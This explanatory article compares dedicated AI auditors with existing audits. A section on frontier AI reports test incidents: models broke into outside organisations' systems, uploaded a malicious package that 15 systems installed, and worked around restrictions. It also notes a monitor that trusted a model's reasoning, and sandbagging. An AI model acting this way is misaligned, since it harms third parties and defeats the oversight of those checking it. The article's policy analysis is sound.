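# Should AI Systems Have Their Own Independent Auditors, or Be Assessed Within Existing Audits?

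## What an AI audit is and where the question came from

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated criteria. It ends in a reported conclusion that others can rely on. Lawmakers began to demand such audits in the early 2020s, in New York City for some automated hiring tools and in the European Union for the systems of the largest online platforms. Governments, companies and researchers still disagree about who should do the audits. Some want independent auditors who specialise in AI. Others want the people who already audit company accounts, certify products and review public programmes to cover AI as part of that work.

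Loose vocabulary makes the disagreement harder to follow. *Assessing AI*, Bogen's (2025) survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, though they want different things from each.

### The terms, applied to a bank's loan model

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to estimate how likely a loan applicant is to repay, based on the applicant's income, debts and payment history. The bank refuses the loan if the estimate falls below a certain level. Applicants care whether the estimates are fair, shareholders care whether they are accurate, and regulators care about both.

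Before the bank launches its lending model, the team that built it lists what could go wrong and tests it on past loans. This is an assessment, meaning any structured review of a system's risks or performance. Organisations often do assessments themselves and without fixed criteria. Later, the bank's internal audit unit, which reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks, examines whether the lending department followed the bank's rules for approving and monitoring models. This internal audit tests the bank's internal controls, which are the procedures an organisation uses to prevent, detect and correct its own errors and breaches. In an independent audit, also called a third-party audit, a body outside the bank with no stake in the result examines the model against the law on lending discrimination and reports its findings. In either audit, the bank is the auditee. Assurance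 is the degree of justified confidence that an audit gives to people outside the bank, who get none from an assessment the bank keeps to itself.

Actual usage is looser than this. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is an agency of the US Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. Its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) observed that the literature uses "audit" and "assessment" without standard definitions, and it counted a review by a model's own developers as a possible internal audit. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024), an appendix to the agency's final report, narrowed "audit" to independent evaluations. The broader usage is hard to avoid, though, because most large companies have an internal audit department.

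An auditor can also be external to the organization it audits without being very independent. Bogen suggests looking at who decides which systems the auditor sees, which questions it may ask, and whether its findings are published. If the bank hires a consultancy to look at one version of the model, and the contract lets the bank withhold the report, a rejected applicant gains little from the auditor being external.

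*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the research, divides AI audits into technology-oriented and process-oriented ones. A technology-oriented auditor would feed the loan model many applications and study the scores. A process-oriented auditor would look at how the bank governs the model, such as who signs off on changes or what happens when the scores drift. Mökander thinks a workable audit needs both, and notes that the researchers who do one seldom talk to those who do the other.

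The word "audit" has another meaning in the social sciences, where an "audit study" is a field experiment, usually one that looks for discrimination. Mökander's example is a 2004 study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés and varied only the names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. Researchers have since tested AI systems in similar ways, and someone could test the bank by sending it matched pairs of invented applicants, without its agreement or knowledge. An accountant's audit depends on the client's cooperation and is largely meant to reassure, while audit studies like these are usually meant to expose a problem. AI auditing draws on both traditions.

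### Three kinds of audit that already exist

The financial audit is the most developed. Mökander dates its modern form to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. In the United States today, independent certified accountants examine a public company's financial statements and its controls over financial reporting. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), a chapter of the same final report, describes the bodies that set and enforce the rules. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit, writes the accounting rules that serve as the audit's criteria. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, sets the rules for auditors, registers and inspects their firms, and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, oversees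 both boards. Investors use the audit to decide whether to trust the accounts, and the Commission can pursue a company that has misled them.

Safety audits and certification deal with physical harm. Workplace safety audits grew out of union demands in industrial Britain. Mökander describes auditors who belong to or are certified by bodies such as the British Safety Council or the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. They use checklists and interviews to compare a business's practices with its own policies and the law. Managers are supposed to fix the problems auditors find, and regulators can force them to. The European version for products is the conformity assessment, a check that a product meets the legal requirements, which it must pass before it can lawfully be sold. Manufacturers do some of these checks themselves, but for many riskier products they must use a notified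 body, an organisation that a European government has designated to do them.

A programme audit, or performance audit, covers public spending. Public auditors such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examine whether a government programme is lawful, effective and economical. Their criteria come from the statute behind the programme, the rules on public money and the programme's stated goals. If a government agency used the bank's model to make small-business loans, a programme auditor could ask whether the money reached the firms the legislature meant to help. GAO reports to Congress and makes recommendations to agencies, but it cannot order an agency to change anything. The result therefore depends on legislators, who control budgets, and on officials' wish to avoid being questioned again.

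### Two choices inside one question

The choice between independent AI auditors and existing audits involves two separate questions. They are whether the auditor sits inside or outside the organisation being audited, and whether AI is the whole subject of the audit or one part of a wider subject. An audit of AI alone is a specialised AI audit, while an existing financial, safety or programme audit that covers AI in its ordinary course is an integrated audit. Any of the four combinations can apply to the loan model.

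| | AI alone | AI within a wider audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor inside the bank** | The internal audit unit examines the loan model on its own | The internal audit unit examines the whole lending department, including the model |
| **Auditor outside the bank** | A firm of AI specialists tests the model for discrimination | The accountants who audit the bank's annual accounts examine the model because its scores feed into the estimate of loan losses |

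People tend to forget the bottom right-hand cell. An integrated audit can be fully independent, because the accountants need not have any more stake in the loan model than the AI specialists do. A specialised audit can also be entirely in-house. The common complaint that companies should not audit themselves is therefore an argument for outside auditors, and has no bearing on whether those auditors should examine AI separately. The claim that AI is too technical for accountants does bear on that, but a bank could address it by hiring specialists into its own audit unit, which would leave people outside the bank no better informed.

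Bogen also works with two dimensions, independence and the breadth of the inquiry, which runs from open-ended exploration of possible harms to a test against a single metric. Breadth is separate from whether the audit covers matters other than AI. For example, a specialist can run one narrow bias test, while a programme auditor can examine everything a benefits algorithm does to claimants.

People bring up the financial audit for two different purposes, which causes further confusion. Some offer it as a model for AI auditing, which would then have standard-setters, a trained profession and an inspector to oversee it. NTIA gathered several such proposals from the public, including oversight boards similar to the PCAOB that would train AI auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on their conflicts of interest. This would create a new profession alongside the accountants.

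Others think AI can be assessed within the existing financial audit. This requires no new profession, but the auditors keep their old criteria. They examine the loan model to decide whether the bank has reported its loan losses fairly. If the model rejects creditworthy borrowers from one part of town but accurately predicts losses on approved loans, the accounts may be in order and the auditors may have nothing to report. To detect that unfairness, either the auditors need broader criteria or someone else has to examine the model.

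One of the proposals that NTIA collected could lead to either separate AI audits or assessment within existing audits. Public companies that develop or use AI would assess their controls over AI risk every year, and auditors would attest to that assessment, much as they do now for controls over financial reporting. NTIA did not specify which auditors. The company's accountants could do it as part of a broader financial audit, or AI specialists could do it separately, using the accountants' method.

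Mökander finds the comparison with financial audits useful but warns that it can carry over assumptions that do not hold for AI. The most obvious is that agreed standards exist. In its request for comment, NTIA contrasted accountants' fairly uniform standards with the far more diverse ones for companies' environmental and social reporting, and expected AI accountability to remain mixed in the near term.

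### How NTIA put the question, and what it answered

The question of whether AI audits should stand alone has no single origin, but NTIA put it to the public unusually directly in its April 2023 request for comment, which contained 34 questions. In question 1d, NTIA asked whether AI audits or assessments should be "folded into other accountability mechanisms" concerned with such goals as human rights, privacy protection, security, and diversity and inclusion. Those are not the goals of a financial audit. NTIA asked in question 12 what parts of the financial assurance system could serve as a model for AI, and in question 19 about AI in public programmes. It asked what internal and external audits are each good for in question 1b, so at this stage it treated the choice between internal and external audits separately from the choice between standalone and folded-in ones.

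NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, according to the overview of its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024). Private individuals sent about 1,250 of them. About 175 came from organisations or their representatives, and nearly half of these came from industry.

NTIA's March 2024 report mixed the two choices together. Its chapter on outside scrutiny, *Independent Evaluations* (2024), opens with the merits of internal evaluation. NTIA reasoned that a company has access to its own material and that in-house methods were more mature than independent ones, which made them suitable for many developers and users of AI. In support, NTIA quoted a comment from the law firm DLA Piper, which saw many benefits in making AI assessments part of existing accountability structures where possible and thought that this "should likely be the default model". The next paragraph begins the case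 against relying on self-assessment.

DLA Piper's sentence is about combining AI reviews with other reviews. NTIA quoted it in a discussion of companies that review themselves, so a reader could easily conclude that combining reviews implies self-review. The wording allows that reading, because the firm wrote of "assessments", not audits, and "accountability structures" might mean an outside auditor or a company's own compliance department. In the sentence as the report quotes it, the firm supports integration as a starting point, with two hedges, but does not say who should be in charge of the combined review.

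NTIA was firmer on self-assessment. It judged that companies' reviews of themselves were "unlikely to be sufficient", because people may be more forgiving than outsiders when they evaluate their own organisation, and because independent evaluation had proved necessary in other fields. It cited the engineers' association IEEE, which had called letting developers certify their own software a clear conflict of interest. NTIA also conceded that companies may conduct internal reviews less rigorously when they are under pressure to publish them.

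The agency's report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), made eight recommendations. The sixth was that federal agencies should use existing or new powers to require independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI systems "as needed", for some systems both before release and at intervals afterwards. This favours outside assessors over internal ones, at least where the risk is high. It leaves open whether AI should have its own auditors or be assessed within existing audits, since an agency that already inspects banks or medical devices could add AI to those inspections. Other recommendations lean towards a separate practice. The first was for guidelines specific to AI audits and auditors, and the seventh mentioned a national registry of AI system audits.

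Some wanted neither arrangement. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation responded that American businesses should hire more AI developers and engineers instead of more auditors and lawyers, and that policymakers should rely on voluntary frameworks.

NTIA could only make recommendations, and federal AI policy soon changed. Its first recommendation built on work that President Biden had assigned to the national standards institute, NIST, in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, according to GAO, and the White House budget office then issued two memoranda to speed up federal agencies' use and purchase of AI. Some support for outside testing remained. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 combined cuts to regulation with a promise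 to build "an AI evaluations ecosystem", according to the law firm Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*. However, "evaluation" is a broader term than "audit" because it includes a developer's testing of its own model.

Under the VET AI Act, a bill proposed in Congress, companies would voluntarily undergo internal and external assurance. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department, NTIA's parent, was ordered to identify "onerous" state AI laws and to write rules that could deny broadband funding to states with certain AI laws. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national AI reporting and transparency standard that would override conflicting state laws.

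## The case for independent auditors who specialise in AI

The most detailed argument for specialised AI audits is about frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that wants all these companies to undergo independent audits. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Kahn (2026) described AVERI as based on the simple idea that AI companies should not "grade their own homework".

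*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside specialists with access to confidential information should check AI developers' safety and security claims, and should compare their systems and practices with relevant standards. The paper starts from the conflict of interest that developers face when they judge their own safety. Publishing more information would not remove the problem, because many of the important facts are confidential and take expertise to interpret. Much of the risk also arises inside the company, where product tests would miss it, and no existing audit has the company's AI safety as its subject. The paper has 48 authors, who do not all endorse every claim in it. Several work for organisations that test AI models or could one day sell audits, so they have some stake in the proposal.

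This argument is narrower than the general debate about AI audits. It does not cover the bank's loan model, which is not a frontier system, and Brundage and colleagues do not discuss audits of companies that merely use AI built by others. But if the bank ran its customer service on a frontier model, they would say that an audit of the bank could be fully credible only if someone had also audited that model.

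### Developers as judges of their own safety

Frontier developers decide when their own models are safe enough to release, while competing to release first. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date. They think even a team free of this pressure may miss things, because close-knit groups tend to suppress doubts and developers cannot foresee every use of their systems. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning from another industry, and blame its failures on excessive self-certification under commercial pressure.

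Supporters of specialist auditors also have some evidence that outside testing helps. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety issues that the developers then fixed. Both are government bodies, so their findings support outside testing in general more than they support a private auditing profession. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, partly because most governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts, and partly to avoid giving one institution all the power over AI oversight.

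Independent audits could also help careful developers commercially. A hospital buying an AI system cannot easily tell a careful developer from a careless one that makes the same claims, so the careful developer bears extra costs and gains little from them. A credible audit would let buyers and insurers see the difference. Brundage argues in *The Launch of AVERI* that companies should not audit themselves, whether AI is a "normal technology" or an unusually dangerous one.

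The conflict of interest is hard to dispute, but it is a reason to use outside auditors of any kind, accountants included.

### Why publication is not enough

Brundage and colleagues want developers to publish more than they do now. But a detailed account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon could help that person, and a full description of a safeguard could help people defeat it. Developers keep some models in-house or release them, with fewer restrictions, only to selected customers, so the public cannot test them. Developers may also leave out the conditions of a test or soften a bad finding when they publish results.

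Auditors would need expertise to interpret even complete records. Suppose a model scores poorly on a test of its ability to plan a cyberattack. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have used weak prompts, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. To tell these apart, an auditor may need to try better prompts, retrain the model on similar tasks or examine its internal workings.

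Other industries already let outsiders see secrets under controlled conditions. Companies open their books to financial auditors and potential buyers, and they pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues propose similar methods for AI, such as having auditors work on company premises, sign nondisclosure agreements and divide sensitive material among the audit team.

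This is a good argument for having AI experts on the audit, but a weaker one for a separate AI audit. The authors list accounting and law firms among the possible providers, and suggest that large professional firms could work with specialist AI testers. An existing audit could bring in the same experts, if enough are available.

### The company as the subject of the audit

The proposed audits would cover four categories of risk:

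- **Intentional misuse**, such as a criminal using a model to carry out cyberattacks or fraud.
- **Unintended system behaviour**, which ranges from an AI agent deleting important files to a model resisting human control.
- **Information security**, including the theft of user data or of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.
- **Emergent social phenomena**, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or its encouragement of self-harm.

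For each category, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Brundage and colleagues tested the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. It covered every incident except those involving other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that caused no very significant harm. They deliberately left out slower effects on society, such as the loss of skills or changes in the economy. The list is still broader than California's and New York's laws on frontier AI, which do not cover the social category.

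The auditor would mainly assess the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues worry about "abstraction errors", in which readers wrongly apply an auditor's correct conclusion about one part of a company to the rest. For example, an auditor might examine the flagship chatbot while employees use an unreleased version with wider permissions, or the company might loosen a filter a week after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still complete a harmful task as an agent, working in many small steps. Or the public product might be secure while the servers that store the weights are not, so a thief could steal the weights and run the model without any of its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

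The auditor would need to examine three things together: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and how the company uses it, and how the company makes decisions. Hardware matters partly because a large amount of unexplained computing might point to a model the auditor has not seen. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, discussed this shift in focus from individual models to the organisations that build them.

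### Harm before any customer was involved

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provided strong evidence for this part of the argument later in 2026. In July, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests. In September, it reported a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

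All four cases occurred in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. Each model was given a fictional target to break into and told that it had no internet access. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products. An outside partner had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. In the case that most concerned Anthropic, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Another case involved an internal research model.

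In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had kept referring to the internet as a simulation. In September, after further experiments, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It found no attempts to conceal anything and no goals beyond the assigned exercises, and it thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

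Less serious cases followed. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), it then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

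These incidents confirm that a developer can harm outsiders before it sells anything. They also involved several parts of the organisation at once: a contractor's mistake, a decision to run without safeguards and a model that behaved badly when it had the chance. An auditor who tested only the finished product would have seen only the model, and with the safeguards switched on. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also supports looking at internal use. For misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) that is known or appears only in certain contexts, it rated catastrophic harm through customers' use as unlikely compared with harm through the company's own internal use.

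An outside auditor might not have caught the problem. Anthropic found and published the incidents itself. The three incidents in the July disclosure comprised six test runs, which a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts uncovered. An auditor who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding even one of the six. Checking whether the test environments were really cut off from the internet would have been a better approach, and might have revealed the fault before any model ran. But that is a check on the company's internal controls, and a good safety auditor from another industry might have thought of it too.

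Preparing for outside scrutiny helped Anthropic find the fourth incident, which its first search had missed. Staff found it while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. But outsiders can also create the danger, as the partner's misconfiguration did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the internet while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Any audit of a developer would also need to cover the people who test its models.

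### The gap in existing audits

The last premise is that nobody else does this work. Brundage and colleagues say that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and that no mechanism exists to confirm developers' safety claims with confidence. This is consistent with the usual purposes of existing audits. Accountants might check whether a developer had properly reported the cost of incidents, and a product certifier would look at what the developer sells, but neither would ordinarily examine how it runs hacking tests on an unreleased model.

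Broadening the criteria of an existing audit could also fill this gap. The case for a new audit is strongest where existing auditors know least about the subject. Frontier developers are probably the best example, and the bank's loan model is a poor one.

### Findings with an expiry condition

An annual audit suits company accounts because they describe a year that has ended, but an AI system can change the day after an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system. If one of these changes in a way that matters, the finding would be downgraded or flagged until an auditor has reviewed it.

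The frequency of checks would match the speed of change. Auditors would examine slow-moving things, such as safety culture and the rules for approving releases, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor the public system's behaviour. Parts of this approach have precedents. An aviation company, for instance, must seek an amendment to its certificate if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

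Deciding which changes matter is the hard part. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be to count as material, but the paper acknowledges that AI has no agreed equivalent. If the threshold is too low, findings will lapse with every minor update, and if it is too high, customers will rely on findings about a system that has since changed substantially. The principle seems right, but nobody has yet shown that it works when systems change as quickly as frontier developers update them.

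### The four AI Assurance Levels

An "audit" can mean anything from a few weeks of testing to years of monitoring. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. The auditor relies heavily on what the company says at the lower levels, but at the higher levels verifies more directly and tries to rule out deliberate deception as well as honest error.

| Level | What the auditor sees | Duration | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can still miss |
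|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: Limited** | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | A few weeks to a few months | Standard tests and the documents show no glaring problems | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practices that differ from the documents; any concealment |
| **2: Moderate** | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of training and test logs; decision records; past incidents; staff from several departments | Months at least | The company's own tests hold up when repeated, and it followed its rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
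| **3: High** | The full internals of all models; training data; continuous monitoring; any decision or process | Several years | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered hardware |
| **4: Very high** | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Continuous | The company is complying, even on the assumption that it would cheat if it could | Entirely new methods of evasion |

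The paper borrows the idea for level 4 from arms control. It suggests that governments might one day need this level to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, because neither government would trust the claims of the other's companies.

In January 2026 the authors considered only level 1 achievable, and said auditors had already carried out early pilots. They expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and better protection for trade secrets. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain and dependent on significant investment. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

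They estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, while levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. They describe these estimates as very uncertain. These sums are small for a leading developer, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle at the lower levels.

METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents suggests that level 2 access is now possible. Anthropic agreed to let METR see a wide range of transcripts and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. However, the investigation concerns four incidents, whereas a level 2 audit would also cover the company's broader safety practices.

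### One safety claim at level 1 and level 2

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguard blocks at least 99% of requests for help writing malicious software. The safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and replies and blocks the ones it flags as harmful.

At level 1, the auditor has three weeks and can reach the model through the developer's programming interface. The auditor finds that the model can write working malicious code when the classifier is switched off, so the safeguard matters. With the classifier on, the auditor sends 300 requests that the developer has never seen, and all of them are blocked. If 1% of such requests normally got through, all 300 would be blocked only about one time in 20.

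The auditor can now report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence against the claim. This finding covers only the version tested and requests like the 300 in the sample. Real attackers keep trying until they find a request that works, and a few weeks of testing may not match what a determined expert would try. The auditor also has to take the developer's word that customers get the same classifier with the same settings.

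At level 2, the auditor has several months and can see how the developer arrived at the 99% figure. The auditor repeats some of the developer's tests, checks whether the developer left out unfavourable ones, and brings in security experts to attack the classifier. It also uses statistical comparisons to help confirm that the model it is examining is the one customers use. Finally, it reads the release records and asks engineers whether anyone approved an exception.

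A level 2 auditor might confirm that the figure is reproducible, that the tested version is the deployed one and that the company followed its own release rules. Or the auditor might find that the classifier blocks 99% of requests in ordinary chats but only 90% when the model works as a coding agent, which a level 1 auditor who tested only the chat product would have missed. Even a level 2 auditor cannot vouch for products outside the sample, or rule out a hidden copy of the model that runs without the classifier.

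In either case, the finding depends on the classifier's settings. If the developer loosens them a month later because customers complain about false alarms, the finding should not stand without a new review.

### The risk of box-ticking

Critics of auditing often say that it turns into paperwork, with companies improving whatever the auditor checks, whether or not anyone becomes safer. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that financial auditing has struggled with too much focus on procedure. Brundage has also warned about a market in which auditors are "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet deadlines and make a profit.

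One proposal is to keep the goals of an audit fixed and let its methods change. Auditors would choose their own measures, widen the inquiry when they found something unexpected, and keep their test questions secret from the company. Too much freedom could let companies shop around for a lenient auditor, so the proposal also includes a body that inspects the auditors.

This is a reasonable answer to companies gaming a fixed test, but it does less about weak criteria. The paper concedes that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards and mostly require companies to have a policy, and that there are no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. An auditor could therefore correctly confirm that a developer had followed an undemanding policy. In the malware example, confirming that the company obeyed its release rules means little if those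 rules permit almost any release.

Someone would have to write better criteria to make these audits much more useful. Accountants or product certifiers would also need criteria for frontier AI, so this is not a reason to prefer existing audits.

### Credibility for risks that nobody can measure

A more serious worry is that an audit could make people trust a company whose risks nobody understands. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that current approaches to auditing AI "can be actively harmful". They think external audits are better than internal ones, which easily become "safety-washing", but only if credible standards exist. Some evaluators accept part of this criticism. In *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, Apollo Research, which tests frontier models, lists false confidence and safety-washing among the possible limitations of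 audits.

*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), describes it as "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and finds little agreement about the key risks. CDT also published Bogen's survey.

Auditing can be hard even with full access, as Anthropic's experience shows. Anthropic said that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. When it recreated part of the worst incident in a simulation, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to the real world. One type of automated monitor would also have missed the worst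 incident, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. An outside auditor using the same tools would face the same problems.

Recent outside reviews have also been fairly limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR. They worked only from the internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions, but a reader's confidence in the review still depends partly on Anthropic's choice not to use those powers. METR expects different terms for future work, after Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators.

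Brundage and colleagues reply that labelling audits honestly prevents false confidence. An audit report would state its level, what the auditor did not examine and why, and the conditions under which its findings would no longer be valid. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion. They also expect auditing to encourage better methods, and want companies to start piloting the higher levels now.

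Labels are more useful to specialists than to the public, because many people will hear only that a company "passed an audit". The paper acknowledges that level 1 would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields, but still calls it one. In one of the paper's sample conclusions, the auditor agrees with the company that "the risk posed by their models is currently low". An auditor working at level 1 has no good basis for saying so about a whole company.

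The objection applies much less to narrower findings. An auditor does not need to measure the chance of a catastrophe to establish whether a test environment was connected to the internet, whether the deployed classifier is the one the company tested, or whether a manager overrode the safety team. Regulators and customers can use these facts even while the larger risk is unknown. Until measurement improves, auditors of frontier developers should report such facts and decline to certify that a company is safe.

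## The case for assessing AI within existing audits

Many of the organisations that use AI are banks, hospitals, employers and government agencies that already answer to an auditor or inspector, and few are frontier developers. Supporters of integrated audits want those auditors and inspectors to examine AI as they would any other tool the organisation relies on. Bank examiners, for example, would look at a bank's loan model when they review its lending.

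### Who holds this position

Much of the written case comes from trade associations and think tanks that answered NTIA's 2023 request for comment, and from letters trade associations have since sent to lawmakers. These groups generally prefer existing rules to a separate audit regime, but they disagree about whether anyone outside a company should check its AI.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2023) comes closest to asking for outside scrutiny of AI within existing oversight. It proposed that the agencies already in charge of each sector decide which AI systems are high-risk there and which checks they need. Its best example was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices that use AI before they go on sale. For most other AI, SIIA thought self-assessment and more transparency would be enough. In *AI Accountability Policy RFC*, the Bipartisan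 Policy Center, a think tank, similarly suggested building on existing mechanisms for privacy, cybersecurity and quality assurance, though it said more about impact assessments than about audits.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) also wanted existing laws to be the foundation of AI policy and warned against duplicating them. But it had "strong apprehensions" about any mandatory third-party audit, so it was not asking existing auditors to do more.

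In *Enhancing AI Accountability*, BSA, the Business Software Alliance, proposes that companies carry out their own impact assessments of high-risk AI, which regulators could request during an investigation. It accepts voluntary third-party audits but opposes mandatory ones until international standards exist to audit against. BSA (2025) repeated this position when it opposed AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions.

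Others oppose audit mandates altogether. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), the part of the think tank ITIF that called for voluntary frameworks, wants regulators to penalise operators of harmful algorithms based on the operators' intent and the harm caused. Chilson and Rinehart, in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, argue that competition and reputation already keep software companies accountable, and that the government should intervene only where it can show a market failure and improve on the result.

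Chilson and Rinehart allow for exceptions because, they say, markets can fail when buyers cannot judge a product or when it affects people who did not choose it. The bank's rejected applicants are arguably in the second position, since the bank picks the model. For AI used by government, where no market applies, Chilson and Rinehart want congressional committees and inspectors general to get timely information. Inspectors general audit federal agencies from within, so even these sceptics favour something close to an integrated audit in the public sector.

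The trade associations have a commercial interest. BSA's members, as listed in its July 2026 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee (BSA, 2026), include OpenAI, Microsoft, Salesforce and Workday, which might have to pay for mandatory audits and submit to them. They also include EY, an accounting firm that could sell such audits. The associations may still be right, but most of them want less outside scrutiny than an integrated external audit would involve.

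### Harm in a particular use

The best argument for integration is that AI does harm in particular uses, and the auditors of those uses know what failure looks like. According to NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024), many commenters wanted sector-specific checks. The Center for Data Innovation goes further and wants regulators to focus on operators instead of developers, because operators make the most important decisions about how algorithms affect society.

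The Center gives the example of two housing authorities that use AI to distribute financial help. One system minimises the number of evictions. The other gives as much help as possible to the family most likely to lose its home, then to the next most likely, until the money runs out. Say the budget is $10,000, the family in most danger needs $8,000, and ten others need $1,000 each. Under the first system, the ten keep their homes and the family in most danger loses its home. Under the second, that family and two others keep their homes, and eight families lose theirs.

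Both systems work as intended, so a test for errors would not distinguish them. The Center concludes that no single definition of fairness can serve as a fixed audit test. But a programme auditor could consider what the legislature wanted the money to achieve. The statute may not settle the question, but it is a better starting point than a general-purpose fairness metric.

The Center's other example is a 2018 plan by Boston's public schools to reorganise bus routes and start times with an algorithm built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The plan would have cut 50 of 650 buses and saved $5 million. It would also have given most students in every ethnic group a start time between 8:00 and 9:00, which white students had been the most likely to have. Parents protested, partly because start times at some elementary schools would have moved from 9:30 to 7:15, and the district scrapped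 the plan. A specialist testing the algorithm for bias would probably have passed it, whereas an auditor of the school system might have asked how families would cope, though that is not certain.

The argument is much weaker for faults that many users share. The Center reports that more than 700 companies rely on a single vendor's tools to screen résumés. It cites research by Kleinberg and Raghavan suggesting that hiring decisions can get worse overall when many firms use the same tool, even if it is the most accurate available. If the tool underrates a good candidate, every firm that uses it turns that candidate away. The Center offers this as a warning against rushing to impose accountability measures on individual companies, but it is equally a problem for audits that assess each use separately. Each employer's auditor would see only that employer's results and might reasonably find nothing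 wrong.

The bank's auditor may also be unable to inspect a model that the bank bought. NTIA noted that companies that deploy AI may lack information about the system, while developers may not know how customers use it. It pointed to finance, where firms such as payroll processors supply audited reports that other companies rely on. An AI vendor could supply similar reports to its customers' auditors. But someone would first have to audit the vendor, and that audit would closely resemble a specialised AI audit.

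Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) agreed that assessors cannot judge a whole system from one element alone, but it drew a different conclusion and asked for several overlapping mechanisms.

### Powers that already exist

Bank supervisors already have the right to examine the bank, whereas a specialist who wants to audit its loan model needs the bank's permission or a new law. The Chamber called this regime "proactive supervision" that can correct risks before they harm consumers, and said financial companies were already applying the Federal Reserve's model risk guidance to AI.

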